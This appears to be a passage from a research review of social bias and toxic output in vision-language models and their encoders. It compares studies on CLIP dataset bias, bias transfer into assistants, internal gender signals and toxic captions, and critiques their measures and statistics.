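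Only the dataset's origin had a significant effect on bias. The baseline was Conceptual 12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on LAION data scored 0.333 higher than the baseline, and those trained on OpenAI's private data scored 0.351 higher. The largest increase, 0.608, was for models trained on data from Data Filtering Networks (DFN), a method in which a neural network selects the best pairs from a web crawl. The most carefully filtered data was associated with the most bias, perhaps because the filter's designers had aimed for accuracy and paid no attention to how groups of people appear.

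That result supports the upstream account, with two reservations. First, some of the 26 tests don't concern people. They measure whether models treat flowers as more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons. These tests gave the largest effects, and the effects were stronger in more accurate models, so part of DFN's high score may reflect these common associations rather than bias about people. Second, developers don't assign datasets at random. Google's WebLI data were used to train the SigLIP models, which also differ from CLIP in other ways, so a regression can't fully separate the effect of the data from the effects of those other differences.

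*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models and reached a different conclusion about DFN. It measured how often models rely on shortcuts, using two tests. In the first, models judge whether a celebrity is blond. They tend to make mistakes on blond men because most blond people in such photographs are women. In the second, models judge whether a car is a city or country type when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may suggest the wrong answer. A model's score is its accuracy on the group of pictures it handles worst. On average, models trained on the larger DFN set had the best score of any dataset on hair colour and the second best on cars.

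The two studies are compatible, because a model can recognise blond men reliably and still associate one racial group with unpleasant words. Better filtering seems to reduce recognition errors, which are close to ordinary accuracy problems, but it may do nothing about the racial associations, which are closer to what most people mean by social bias. A developer who chose DFN because of its results on the hair-colour test could end up with an encoder that has more social bias.

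Sarridis and colleagues also found that a larger dataset went with better scores on both tests, whereas Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of dataset size. The rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated, show how much less model size matters as the shortcuts multiply:

| | General image recognition | Hair colour (one shortcut) | Cars (two shortcuts) |
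|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The paper also attributes a gain of 25 percentage points on the car test to careful data selection, based on average scores for models trained on two datasets of about two billion pairs each. This overstates the effect of selection, because the two averages cover different models. Encoders trained on the less selective dataset scored anywhere from 27% to 71%, so the data can't be the whole explanation, at least for shortcuts of this kind.

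### Separating the data from the size of the model

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative, but they depend on how researchers measure bias. A common measure for image search is MaxSkew. A model ranks a pool of photographs by how well they match a phrase such as "a photo of a clever person". If $p_g$ is a group's share of the top *k* results and $q_g$ its share of the pool, then

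$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_g \ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

Suppose the pool is half men and half women, and 700 of the top 1,000 images show men. The value is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for women. MaxSkew is the larger of the two, 0.34. It would be 0 if the top 1,000 were also half men and half women.

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the relative gap between two groups' rates. If the pool above held 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the model would have picked 14% of the men and 6% of the women, and the measure would be (14 − 6)/6 = 1.33. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

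One study compared a small and a large encoder (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14), training each size with the same objective on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, on LAION-400M and on LAION's two billion pairs. One of its tests measures how unequally a model applies crime-related labels to women and men, with 0 meaning equal treatment. The test was run on FairFace, a set of cropped portraits, and on PATA, which shows people in everyday scenes.

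| Training data | Encoder | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | small | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | large | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | small | 0.45 | 1.86 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | large | 2.18 | 3.10 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | small | 1.07 | 1.98 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | large | 2.65 | 1.24 |

Changing only the training data from OpenAI's to LAION-400M made the large encoder's gap between women and men roughly ten times as wide on FairFace and fifteen times as wide on PATA. For the small encoder, the same change narrowed the gap on FairFace and widened it on PATA. Enlarging the encoder reduced the gap with OpenAI's data but increased it with LAION-400M. More LAION data narrowed the large encoder's gap on PATA from 3.10 to 1.24, although Al Sahili and colleagues write that it made every measure worse. Their abstract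 also says LAION gives better gender fairness than OpenAI's data, which is the opposite of the large-encoder results here.

Relative gaps between groups can also mislead when a label is rare. The large LAION-400M encoder applied crime labels to 3% of the FairFace portraits, and OpenAI's large encoder applied them to 13%. The relative gap between women and men was far larger for the LAION-400M encoder, but OpenAI's encoder mislabelled about four times as many people.

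In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) found a similar interaction between data and model size. They gave LAION-trained encoders 597 standardised portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts and had each encoder choose among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". When the training data grew from 400 million to two billion pairs, the share of Black men that the large encoder labelled "criminal" rose from 12% to 77%. For the small encoder, it fell from 99% to 80%.

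More data widened the gap between how often both encoders labelled Black and white men criminals, even where it made the insult less frequent. In the large encoder, the rate for white men rose from 8% to 61%, and the gap grew from 4 to 16 percentage points. In the small encoder, the rate for white men fell from 89% to 33%, and the gap grew from 10 to 46 points. The researchers concede that other labels or a differently worded prompt could easily reverse such results, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

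These comparisons suggest that the data supply the associations, while the size of the encoder and the details of training affect how strongly it expresses them. This counts against the simple version of the upstream account, in which a given dataset produces a given amount of bias. The conclusion is tentative because the controlled comparisons include very few encoders per combination, and nobody knows how much the numbers would change if developers trained the same encoder twice from different random starting weights.

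### What would settle the question

All of these studies examined encoders that others had already trained. A direct test would alter the data and train new encoders on it. Researchers could choose several hundred occupations and, for half of them, resample the pairs so that women and men appear equally often. They would leave the other half unchanged and keep the total number of pairs, the architecture and the training recipe the same. They would also need to train several encoders on each version of the data to see how much bias varies by chance.

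If direct co-occurrence causes the bias, the encoder's gender bias should shrink for the altered occupations and stay about the same for the rest. If it persists for the altered occupations, it must have another cause, perhaps indirect associations between words. Training on versions of the data with the share of women set at 20%, 50% and 80% would also show whether the encoder amplifies the imbalance in its training data, which R² cannot show.

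Girrbach and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data as the next step for race and ethnicity, where their own test failed for lack of examples. They also point out that studying how the training procedure affects inherited bias will require training CLIP from scratch. Small experiments may not be enough. In Sarridis and colleagues' comparison, models trained on 13 million CommonPool pairs recognised only 4% of everyday images correctly, against 75% for those trained on 12.8 billion. Larger encoders can also respond to the same data in the opposite way from smaller ones, so the experiment would have to include encoders of the size developers use in multimodal systems.

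## Whether social bias survives fine-tuning into an assistant

An encoder's bias affects an assistant's users only if it shows up in what the finished assistant writes. Researchers speak of bias transfer when a pretrained model's bias causes bias in a system fine-tuned from it. An encoder's bias may not transfer, because the encoder's output reaches users only through a newly trained connector and a language model with its own associations. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree, with one finding that an encoder's bias carries over almost completely and the other finding hardly any relationship.

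### Encoders used without further training

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on retrieval, which means ranking texts by how well they match a picture, or pictures by how well they match a text. The models did this without further training.

One of their experiments used 1,000 portraits of Black women. The researchers measured how much closer each portrait's vector lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones, with every word placed in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy." For each portrait, they then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching sentences from about 20,000, and averaged human pleasantness ratings of the words in those sentences. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures whether portraits with more negative associations also tend to retrieve more negative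 words.

The correlation ρ averaged 0.83 across 114 analyses of this kind, which covered six groups defined by race and gender. It was 0.86 when the test involved pleasantness but no social groups, so bias passed into the search results about as reliably as ordinary meaning did. The correlation was higher in larger and more accurate models.

A high correlation is to be expected, because both measurements use similarities between the same vectors. Ghate and colleagues argue that the result still isn't trivial, since the correlation differed between groups and was weaker for those underrepresented in the data. They concede that their design doesn't fully establish causation. The study is good evidence about image search and other products that use an encoder unchanged, but it doesn't show what happens once training changes the vectors.

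### Ten encoders joined to one language model

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, came closer to testing inheritance properly by varying only the encoder. They measured the bias of 29 CLIP-type encoders and chose ten with similar general accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. They joined each one to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, using a small-scale version of the LLaVA recipe. The encoder and language model stayed frozen, so training changed only the connector. They trained all ten systems on the same 558,000 captioned images and the same set of questions and instructions.

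The researchers measured two kinds of bias before and after this training. The first is unequal performance, such as answering questions about men more accurately than those about women. The second is a false association between a group and an output.

| | Unequal performance | False association |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | how often it finds the right caption for pictures of each group | MaxSkew, the over-representation of one group in search results |
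| Finished system, answering questions | accuracy for each group | whether its answers are tied to gender or skin tone more closely than the correct answers are |
| Finished system, writing captions | caption quality for each group | whether a classifier can guess the group more easily from its captions than from human ones |

For unequal performance, they rescaled the groups' scores to add up to 1 and measured how far the result was from an even split:

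$$d = \sum_{a} p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{1/n}$$

Here $p_a$ is group *a*'s share of the total and *n* is the number of groups. If a system scores 80% on pictures of men and 70% on pictures of women, the shares are 0.533 and 0.467, and *d* is about 0.002. Swapping the two scores would give the same *d*, so it measures the size of a gap but not its direction.

Ramos and colleagues calculated 28 rank correlations across combinations of encoder measure, system measure and attribute. The strongest was 0.61, between an encoder's bias by ethnicity and the finished system's bias by skin tone, which are not quite the same attribute. Its p-value was 0.06, and no other correlation came closer to significance. They also found that systems built on encoders that found captions more reliably for lighter-skinned people did not consistently answer questions about those people more accurately.

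They attribute this to convergence. Every connector has to translate its encoder's vectors into a form that the same frozen language model can use, so with enough training the systems should end up alike. To test this, they measured how similar each encoder's vectors were for every pair of photographs in a test set, then compared these lists of similarities between encoders. The average similarity of the lists was 0.940 for the original encoders and 0.994 after the connectors. They therefore call the encoder's bias "largely irrelevant" to the finished system's bias.

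### What the null result rules out

That conclusion is too strong for ten systems. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test of this size would detect it only about three times in ten. But if that were the true correlation in all 28 tests, about eight should have been significant, and none were. The tests aren't independent, because they share encoders and measures, but the study is still reasonable evidence against moderate transfer across all the biases tested. It can't rule out weak transfer, or strong transfer of a few particular biases.

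Noisy measurements would hide transfer too. The observed correlation between two imperfect measures is roughly

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities, the share of the variation in each score that reflects real differences between models. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.35.

Ramos and colleagues' own results suggest that reliability is a problem. They sorted one set of photographs into groups by theme, such as sports or guitars, and measured the 29 encoders' bias on each group. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the full set had the highest on pictures with guitars. The gender-bias ranking on guitar pictures had a correlation of −0.12 with the overall ranking, and only the ranking on watermarked photographs correlated significantly with it, at 0.59. The researchers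 interpret this as bias varying between kinds of picture. Some of the variation may also be chance, because they accepted groups with as few as 100 images.

Finished assistants show the same instability. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) compared six assistants' error rates on pictures of men and women. Phi-3.5-vision had almost identical error rates for both when it captioned everyday photographs. When it had to choose "his" or "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his patient", its error rate was 36 percentage points higher for men. MiniCPM-o was also nearly even on captions, but its error rate on the same pronoun test was 45 points higher for women. For three of the six assistants, the gender with the higher error rate changed between two sets of captioning pictures. Those reversals mean little, because the smaller set had 119 pictures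 of each gender and each assistant's gap there came from a single picture.

Details unrelated to gender also affect the scores. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) shows this with changes to test images as small as a shift in hue or a masked object. A weak correlation between two such measures is therefore less informative about transfer than it seems.

The evidence for convergence also has a weakness. Ramos and colleagues compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is high whenever all the numbers in both lists are large and positive. Suppose two connectors each produce similarities between photographs that average 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if the lists were uncorrelated, the cosine between them would be 0.81/(0.81 + 0.0025), or about 0.997. The rise from 0.940 to 0.994 could thus mean that the systems came to agree on which pairs are most alike, or that each connector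 made all photographs look more similar. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them would distinguish these explanations. Even if the systems do agree about photographs in general, they could still represent gender or skin tone differently, because these affect only a small part of each vector.

The choice of tasks also matters. Stereotypes have much more room to influence a judgement about which of two strangers is more trustworthy than the answers to most questions about everyday photographs, which are plainly visible, such as the colour of a bus. Freezing the language model also limits how far the result generalises. LLaVA and Qwen3-VL both retrain theirs, so their connectors have no fixed target to converge on.

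### Why the two studies can both be right

Ghate and colleagues ranked portraits within one model, whereas Ramos and colleagues ranked models against each other. A system could keep most of its encoder's associations even if noise reordered the ranking of ten similarly biased encoders.

Another reason is that a LLaVA-type assistant keeps only the encoder's image network, so any bias that came from the text network is gone before fine-tuning begins. An encoder can associate pictures of women with the word "housewife" because of where its image network places the pictures or where its text network places the word, and retrieval uses both networks. All of Ramos and colleagues' measures of encoder bias relied on the text network, so they may partly reflect a component that the finished systems no longer had.

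Earlier studies mostly agree with Ramos and colleagues, who summarise several of them. Steed and colleagues (2022) found that in text models, the bias of a finished classifier depended strongly on its fine-tuning data and little on the bias of the pretrained model. Yet changing the bias of the fine-tuning data affected only models without pretraining, which suggests that pretraining still matters in some way. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that pretrained vision models passed on bias when fine-tuning data were scarce or biased, but that ample data made the models converge. Cabello and colleagues (2023) found no consistent relationship between bias before and after fine-tuning in models that combine images and text. But in the same study, as Ghate and colleagues note, further pretraining on gender-neutral data reduced the gaps between groups.

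Wang and Russakovsky's result is the most useful for predicting what will happen in assistants. Half a million captions may be enough to teach a connector to recognise buses and dogs but include few examples relevant to any particular association about people. If so, a stereotype should survive where the fine-tuning data contain little that bears on it, even in a system that has otherwise converged with comparable systems.

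These studies mostly test whether bias disappears, but joining an image model to a language model could also increase it. Srinivasan and Bisk, in work first circulated in 2021, found that VL-BERT, an early model for images and text, reinforced and exaggerated gender stereotypes. An assistant can learn to associate nurses with women from both captions and ordinary prose, and the two biases may add up.

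### The language model's share

Ramos and colleagues used the same language model, Phi-3, in all ten systems, which leaves another explanation for their results. If the systems took most of their stereotypes from Phi-3, changing the encoder would make little difference. The upstream account would then still hold for language models, though not for encoders.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing an assistant with its own base model. A natural starting point is *BBQ* (2021), a text-only test with questions about nine kinds of social bias, including age, race and religion. A typical question introduces two people and asks which of them did something bad. Some versions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The models tested in 2021 got at most 67.5% of these versions right, and up to 77% of their errors matched a stereotype.

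*SB-Bench* (2025), also known as BBQ-V, pairs questions of this kind with photographs to test multimodal systems. If an assistant did worse on it than its base language model did on the original text version, *BBQ*, that would not show that fine-tuning had made the assistant more biased, because the photographs and different wording could also have affected the score. *BBQ*, public since 2021, may also have been in the base model's training data. *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, which introduces another picture version of the test, treats such contamination as a problem that evaluations have to address.

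*Edu-MMBias* (2026) removed one of these complications by giving the same system, GPT-4o, pictures and then descriptions in educational settings. It measured bias as the distance from 0.5, the score at which a model favours neither group. The bias was negligible with descriptions but rose sharply with images, especially for race, socio-economic status and health.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for 13 systems in *CSR-Bench*. Each of their 378 bias questions comes with a picture of two or more people and asks for a judgement the picture can't support, such as who should get a loan or who has the shorter temper. A good answer therefore declines to choose. For the text-only control, they had Gemini merge each picture and question into one written sentence. The table gives the share of questions on which each system declined to judge.

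| System | Description | Picture | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.4% | 4.5% | −21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 38.5% | −13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 34.8% | −13.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 47.9% | 13.6% | −34.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 34.8% | 47.2% | +12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 18.9% | −29.0 |

Ten of the 13 systems were more willing to make an unfounded judgement when they had a picture, and the share of questions declined fell by an average of 12 points. The exact sizes of the changes are doubtful because the paper gives two different scores for some systems. Gemma 3 4B declined 44.4% of the picture questions in one table and 22.8% in another. Using the lower figure changes its 5-point rise to a 16-point fall, which slightly strengthens the general pattern.

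Liu and colleagues suggest that a picture gives a false sense of additional evidence. A simpler possible explanation is that the written version has to put the contrast into words, for instance that one man has neck tattoos and the other wears a suit. Those words may resemble the many texts about prejudice in a model's training data, and so prompt it to decline. A photograph shows the contrast without those words. Either way, the pattern fits the image-input account better than a simple inheritance of stereotypes, since the same system becomes more likely to stereotype when only the form of the input changes.

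The two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B did equally well on text descriptions, but the reasoning version declined far fewer of the picture questions. Differences in later training evidently changed how the model responds to photographs of people while barely affecting its answers to text alone, so a developer who tested only text questions would have missed the change.

Even when the questions were asked without pictures, no system declined much more than half of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the underlying language models lack awareness of bias. That may well be right, but they tested the finished assistants on text alone, not the underlying models. Vicuna could already have had the weakness behind LLaVA-1.5's 26.4%, or fine-tuning could have introduced it, just as fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests on XSTest.

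### Gender signals inside the models

Output tests can also miss bias that a system has learned not to express. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, looked for such bias in the vectors for image tokens across the layers of four assistants. They generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations and had a person remove any that revealed gender.

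When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the assistants almost always avoided mentioning gender. LLaVA sometimes mentioned it, usually describing the worker as a man. But when asked "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", all four guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which every model mostly guessed "female". The assistants seemed to treat men as the default, since repeating occupational stereotypes alone would have led them to guess that the hairdressers were women.

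To see what the models encoded internally, the researchers compared each image token with a balanced list of gendered words, such as "father" and "wife". At a given layer, they converted the token's vector into the form the model uses for text, found the *k* nearest words on the list and averaged their genders:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i$$

A female word has a $g_i$ of +1 and a male word has −1. With *k* set to 20, a token whose neighbours are 14 female and 6 male words scores 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction.

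For firefighters, the vectors leaned male from the first layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers, but the lean collapsed towards the end, and the models mostly answered "male". The researchers found no occupation with the reverse pattern. The score appears sound, since shuffling the gender labels on the word list removed 98% of the signal, and scenes without people scored close to zero. The signal also seems to influence answers, since adding a female direction to the middle layers changed "male" guesses to "female", while adding a random vector of the same size did not.

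To find the source, Marin-Llobet and colleagues then tested a version of Qwen2-VL from before instruction tuning. It showed the same collapse in a milder form, so instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the pattern rather than created it. When the researchers typed the name of an occupation instead of showing a picture, the female signal for nurses, florists and librarians grew in the last layers. They infer that the associations come from the image encoder, not the language model.

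The first inference is sound but limited. The earlier version of Qwen2-VL could already process images, so it had been through joint training and can't show what the text-only base model was like. The second inference goes too far. The female signal fades inside the language model's own layers, after the encoder has run, and joint training may have taught those layers to handle image tokens differently from words. The typed test makes it unlikely that the language model's handling of text is the only cause of the collapse, but showing that the encoder is the cause would require replacing it.

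The hairdresser result suggests another reason why studies of bias transfer find so little. An encoder may learn from web captions that hairdressers are women, and the association may survive in the assistant's middle layers even though the assistant answers "male". Anyone who compared the encoder's bias with the assistant's answers would conclude that nothing had carried over. This matters in practice because companies reuse such internal vectors for image search, ranking and screening, which may bypass the last layers that suppress the association.

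### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies varies the encoder, the language model and the fine-tuning data within one design. A researcher could do so with four encoders, four language models and two sets of fine-tuning examples, training each of the 32 combinations three times from different random starting weights. The encoders should have the same architecture but different training data, because the source of the data was the best predictor of bias in the 131-encoder comparison described earlier. The two fine-tuning sets should differ only in their examples about people, with one following common stereotypes and the other balanced. A finished system's bias is then a sum of contributions:

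$$b = \mu + E + L + F + I + \varepsilon$$

Here μ is the average over all systems, and *E*, *L* and *F* are the effects of the encoder, the language model and the fine-tuning set. *I* covers effects that appear only in particular combinations of these, and ε is the variation between repeated training runs. Under the upstream account, *E* or *L* should explain most of the differences between systems, while under the fine-tuning account *F* should. A large ε would mean that earlier comparisons, which rarely repeated their training runs, were unlikely to detect any of these effects.

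The test pictures would need to be controlled as carefully as the training. One method, from *Melange* (2026), splits each written *BBQ* scenario into a scene and two characters and rebuilds it as a picture, so researchers could change one character and keep everything else the same. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) used open-ended prompts with a related image collection, SocialCounterfactuals. Similar prompts would add free-form descriptions to the multiple-choice answers. Each system and its base language model, before any joint training, should also answer the same questions from written descriptions. If the image-input account is right, the gap between descriptions and pictures will appear in nearly every combination of parts.

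LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours to train on a machine with eight processors, so 96 systems of that size would need about 2,500 hours on one such machine, or ten to eleven days on ten. Training part of the grid again with the language models frozen would directly test Ramos and colleagues' explanation that a fixed language model makes the systems converge. If they are right, the encoders should have a smaller effect in the frozen systems than in those whose language models could change.

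## Offensive text in captions, answers and generated images

Social bias usually becomes visible only over many answers, but offensive text can appear in a single one, even when nobody asks for it. For instance, someone who wants a caption for a holiday photo might get a sexual remark. Many systems pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so unlikely words sometimes appear. If a caption has a one-in-100,000 chance of containing an insult, a service that writes a million captions a day will produce about ten insulting captions a day.

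Several things can make a multimodal model more likely to produce offensive text. The base language model may have learned slurs from web text and never had safety tuning, so it can produce them whatever the picture shows. The image-text data may include abusive captions, like the roughly three in a thousand that a classifier rated as hateful in samples from LAION's collections. The input picture may also be explicit or violent, which makes the model more likely to use the words that usually accompany such pictures online. Running the base model on text alone would show how much it contributes, and giving the finished system harmless pictures would remove the effect of the input.

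### Captions for explicit and violent pictures

The largest set of measurements comes from *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023), which tested captioning models that are now long out of date. Each model wrote ten captions for each of 21,559 pictures that the researchers classed as toxic: 8,595 pornographic images, 1,305 bloody images and 11,659 photographs of protests, which served as the violent category. Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw for rating online comments, scored each caption's toxicity from 0 to 1.

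The main measure, toxicity probability, is the share of pictures for which at least one caption scored above 0.5:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_{k=1,\dots,10} P_T(y_{i,k}) > 0.5\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of pictures, $y_{i,k}$ is the *k*-th caption for picture *i*, $P_T$ is that caption's toxicity score, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

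| Model | All pictures | Pornographic | Protest | Bloody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 0.74% | 1.69% | 0.04% | 0.77% |
| GIT | 11.57% | 26.71% | 0.33% | 12.41% |
| GRIT | 12.79% | 20.79% | 6.96% | 12.18% |
| LLaVA | 29.25% | 65.47% | 5.17% | 6.05% |
| BLIP | 32.51% | 77.89% | 1.87% | 7.74% |
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO captions | 37.61% | 89.39% | 2.64% | 9.35% |
| BLIP-2 | 40.41% | 95.03% | 3.84% | 7.82% |

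BLIP-2's 40% is the share of pictures for which at least one of ten captions scored above 0.5 for toxicity, so the share of captions that were toxic could be much lower. If each caption has an independent chance *p* of scoring above 0.5, the chance that at least one in ten does is $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which is 40% when *p* is 5%. With a hundred captions per picture and the same *p*, the figure would be 99%.

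Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, WInToRe, which doesn't grow with the number of captions. It counts how many inputs and how many outputs exceed each of a series of thresholds, and averages the difference. With many evenly spaced thresholds, this comes to

$$\text{WInToRe} \approx \overline{P_T(\text{inputs})} - \overline{P_T(\text{outputs})}$$

where the bars stand for averages. A higher value means a less toxic model. All the models received the same pictures, so any gap between two of them comes from their captions. BLIP-2 scored 0.648 and CLIP-ViL 0.890, so BLIP-2's captions were on average about 0.24 more toxic on Perspective's scale.

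CLIP-ViL produced the fewest toxic captions even though it uses CLIP's image encoder, so a web-trained encoder is evidently not enough to make a system write offensive text. Wang and colleagues point to the rest of the training. The three least toxic models, including CLIP-ViL, learned from small curated datasets such as COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The more toxic models used larger and noisier web data, and some also started from language models without safety tuning, such as OPT, the base of this version of BLIP-2.

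Fine-tuning BLIP-2 on COCO's curated captions did little to reduce offensive text. It lowered the overall rate by less than three percentage points and slightly raised the rate for bloody pictures. One reason may be that BLIP-2's language model stays frozen during this fine-tuning and so keeps its whole vocabulary. Another may be that COCO contains almost nothing like the test pictures. This gap may also make CLIP-ViL's results look better than they should, since the model perhaps avoided explicit words because it had hardly ever seen them and could not describe such pictures properly.

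The language model can't be the only source either. GRIT's text component is a small network with no earlier training on text, yet GRIT had the highest rate on protest photographs. Some of that may come from how the captions were sampled. Wang and colleagues replaced GRIT's usual search for the most likely caption with random sampling, which made its captions worse. In a separate test on GIT, one form of random sampling produced the most toxic captions of four methods.

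### When an accurate caption counts as toxic

About 94% of the pictures for which BLIP-2 wrote a toxic caption were pornographic. "A naked woman on a bed" can be an accurate caption for such a picture, but Wang and colleagues treat the word "naked" as offensive. Perspective can't check whether a caption fits the picture because it receives only the text. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and argue that it was never fit for the central role it acquired. Jigsaw defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, a definition that has little to do with captions. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

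This objection greatly weakens the headline figures but doesn't invalidate them, since GIT also produced plain profanity, which no picture requires. The protest photographs give a better idea of how often models add offensive language unnecessarily, because a caption can describe a crowd with banners without any offensive word. BLIP-2's rate on these photographs was 3.84%, which could arise from as few as four toxic captions in a thousand. Even this rate doesn't measure ordinary use, because the captioning test included no harmless pictures for comparison.

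Nobody will be able to repeat the measurement exactly. Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic in one well-known set. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Ideally, a replacement would have people judge each caption next to its picture and record whether the caption is explicit, abusive or both.

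### Adding toxic examples and taking toxicity out

To see how much the training data matter, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the captioning models on sets of image-text pairs, 1% to 10% of which were toxic. In one series, the toxic pairs combined harmless pictures with offensive captions. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, the large version of GIT wrote a toxic caption for 20.86% of the test pictures, up from 12.60%. Pairs in which both the picture and the caption were toxic had a stronger effect.

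A few thousand examples added late in training can therefore make a model clearly more offensive, as the fine-tuning account predicts. The fine-tuned GIT was compared with the original, not with a copy fine-tuned only on clean pairs, so fine-tuning in general might have caused part of the rise. BLIP-2's small improvement after training on COCO makes that less likely. The effect also didn't grow steadily, since GIT was more toxic with 5% offensive captions than with 7% or 10%. The usual quality scores didn't reveal the problem. GIT's captions matched human ones better after the offensive training, presumably because most of the new examples were good captions.

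Wang and colleagues then tried to remove toxicity with a small extra network, *f*, placed after the image encoder. The rest of the captioning model stayed frozen. In simplified form, training minimises

$$-\log q(\text{caption} \mid f(z)) + \beta\, D(f(z), a)$$

where *z* holds the encoder's vectors, *q* is the probability that the model gives to the training caption, and *a* records whether the example is toxic. *D* measures how much the altered vectors still reveal about *a*, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The layer thus has to pass on what the model needs for its caption while hiding whatever marks the example as toxic. It learned from 5,000 harmless pairs and 5,000 toxic ones.

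| Large version of BLIP | Toxicity probability | Match between caption and picture (CLIPScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.56% | 28.2 |
| With a list of banned words | 26.69% | 28.0 |
| With the detoxification layer | 5.15% | 17.5 |

The layer removed most of the toxicity but also lowered the captions' quality scores, a drawback that Wang and colleagues play down. They attribute the lower scores mainly to missing offensive words, which hurt measures that count words shared with reference captions. But banning offensive words directly barely changed CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the picture. With the layer, GIT's score on a measure of whether captions name the right objects and relations fell from 14.1 to 4.7. The layer more likely hides much of the picture along with the toxicity. Two people who compared 50 pairs of captions did rate the detoxified versions of BLIP and GIT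 about as highly as the originals, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate loss of quality.

The layer changes only what the language component receives about the picture, so its success means that most of the offensive captions depended on that input. The model can still write every offensive word it could before, and a user's typed question might prompt it to do so, though a captioning test can't show this.

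A later method works inside the language model. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, looked for neurons that respond more strongly to toxic examples than to harmless ones. Each neuron gets a score *a*, the probability that it is more active on a randomly chosen toxic example than on a harmless one, and the method multiplies the output of high-scoring neurons by

$$\lambda = 2(1-a)$$

A neuron with a score of 0.9 keeps a fifth of its output, while one with a score of 0.5, which is no better than chance, would keep all of it. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5% without retraining. Most of these answers were responses to harmful requests, so the figure is weak evidence about unprompted insults. The paper attributes the problem to poorly curated pretraining data, but it tested only finished systems, including LLaVA-1.5, and the neurons could have acquired their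 role at any stage of training.

### An audit of LLaVA's training captions

The most direct way to deal with toxic pairs is to delete them before training. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, did this for the 558,000 captioned images used in the first training stage of LLaVA-1.5. LlavaGuard, a multimodal model that sorts unsafe images into nine categories and explains each decision in writing, flagged 7,600 images. A second language model, Command R+, reviewed LlavaGuard's output and confirmed 7,111 of them. Toxic-BERT, a classifier trained on online comments, flagged 892 captions with more than 80% confidence.

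The two lists together contained 7,531 pairs, or 1.35% of the dataset, and the researchers removed them all. Only 472 pairs were on both lists. Another 420 had a flagged caption but an image that passed, so checking only the images would have missed nearly half of the flagged captions.

Kanjula and colleagues published the cleaned dataset but didn't train a model on it. They left measuring the accuracy of their filters and testing the safety of a resulting model to future work. The second check on the images was limited because Command R+ worked from LlavaGuard's written verdicts. It could reject a poorly argued verdict, but it couldn't detect that LlavaGuard had misinterpreted an image, and it didn't review the images that LlavaGuard had passed.

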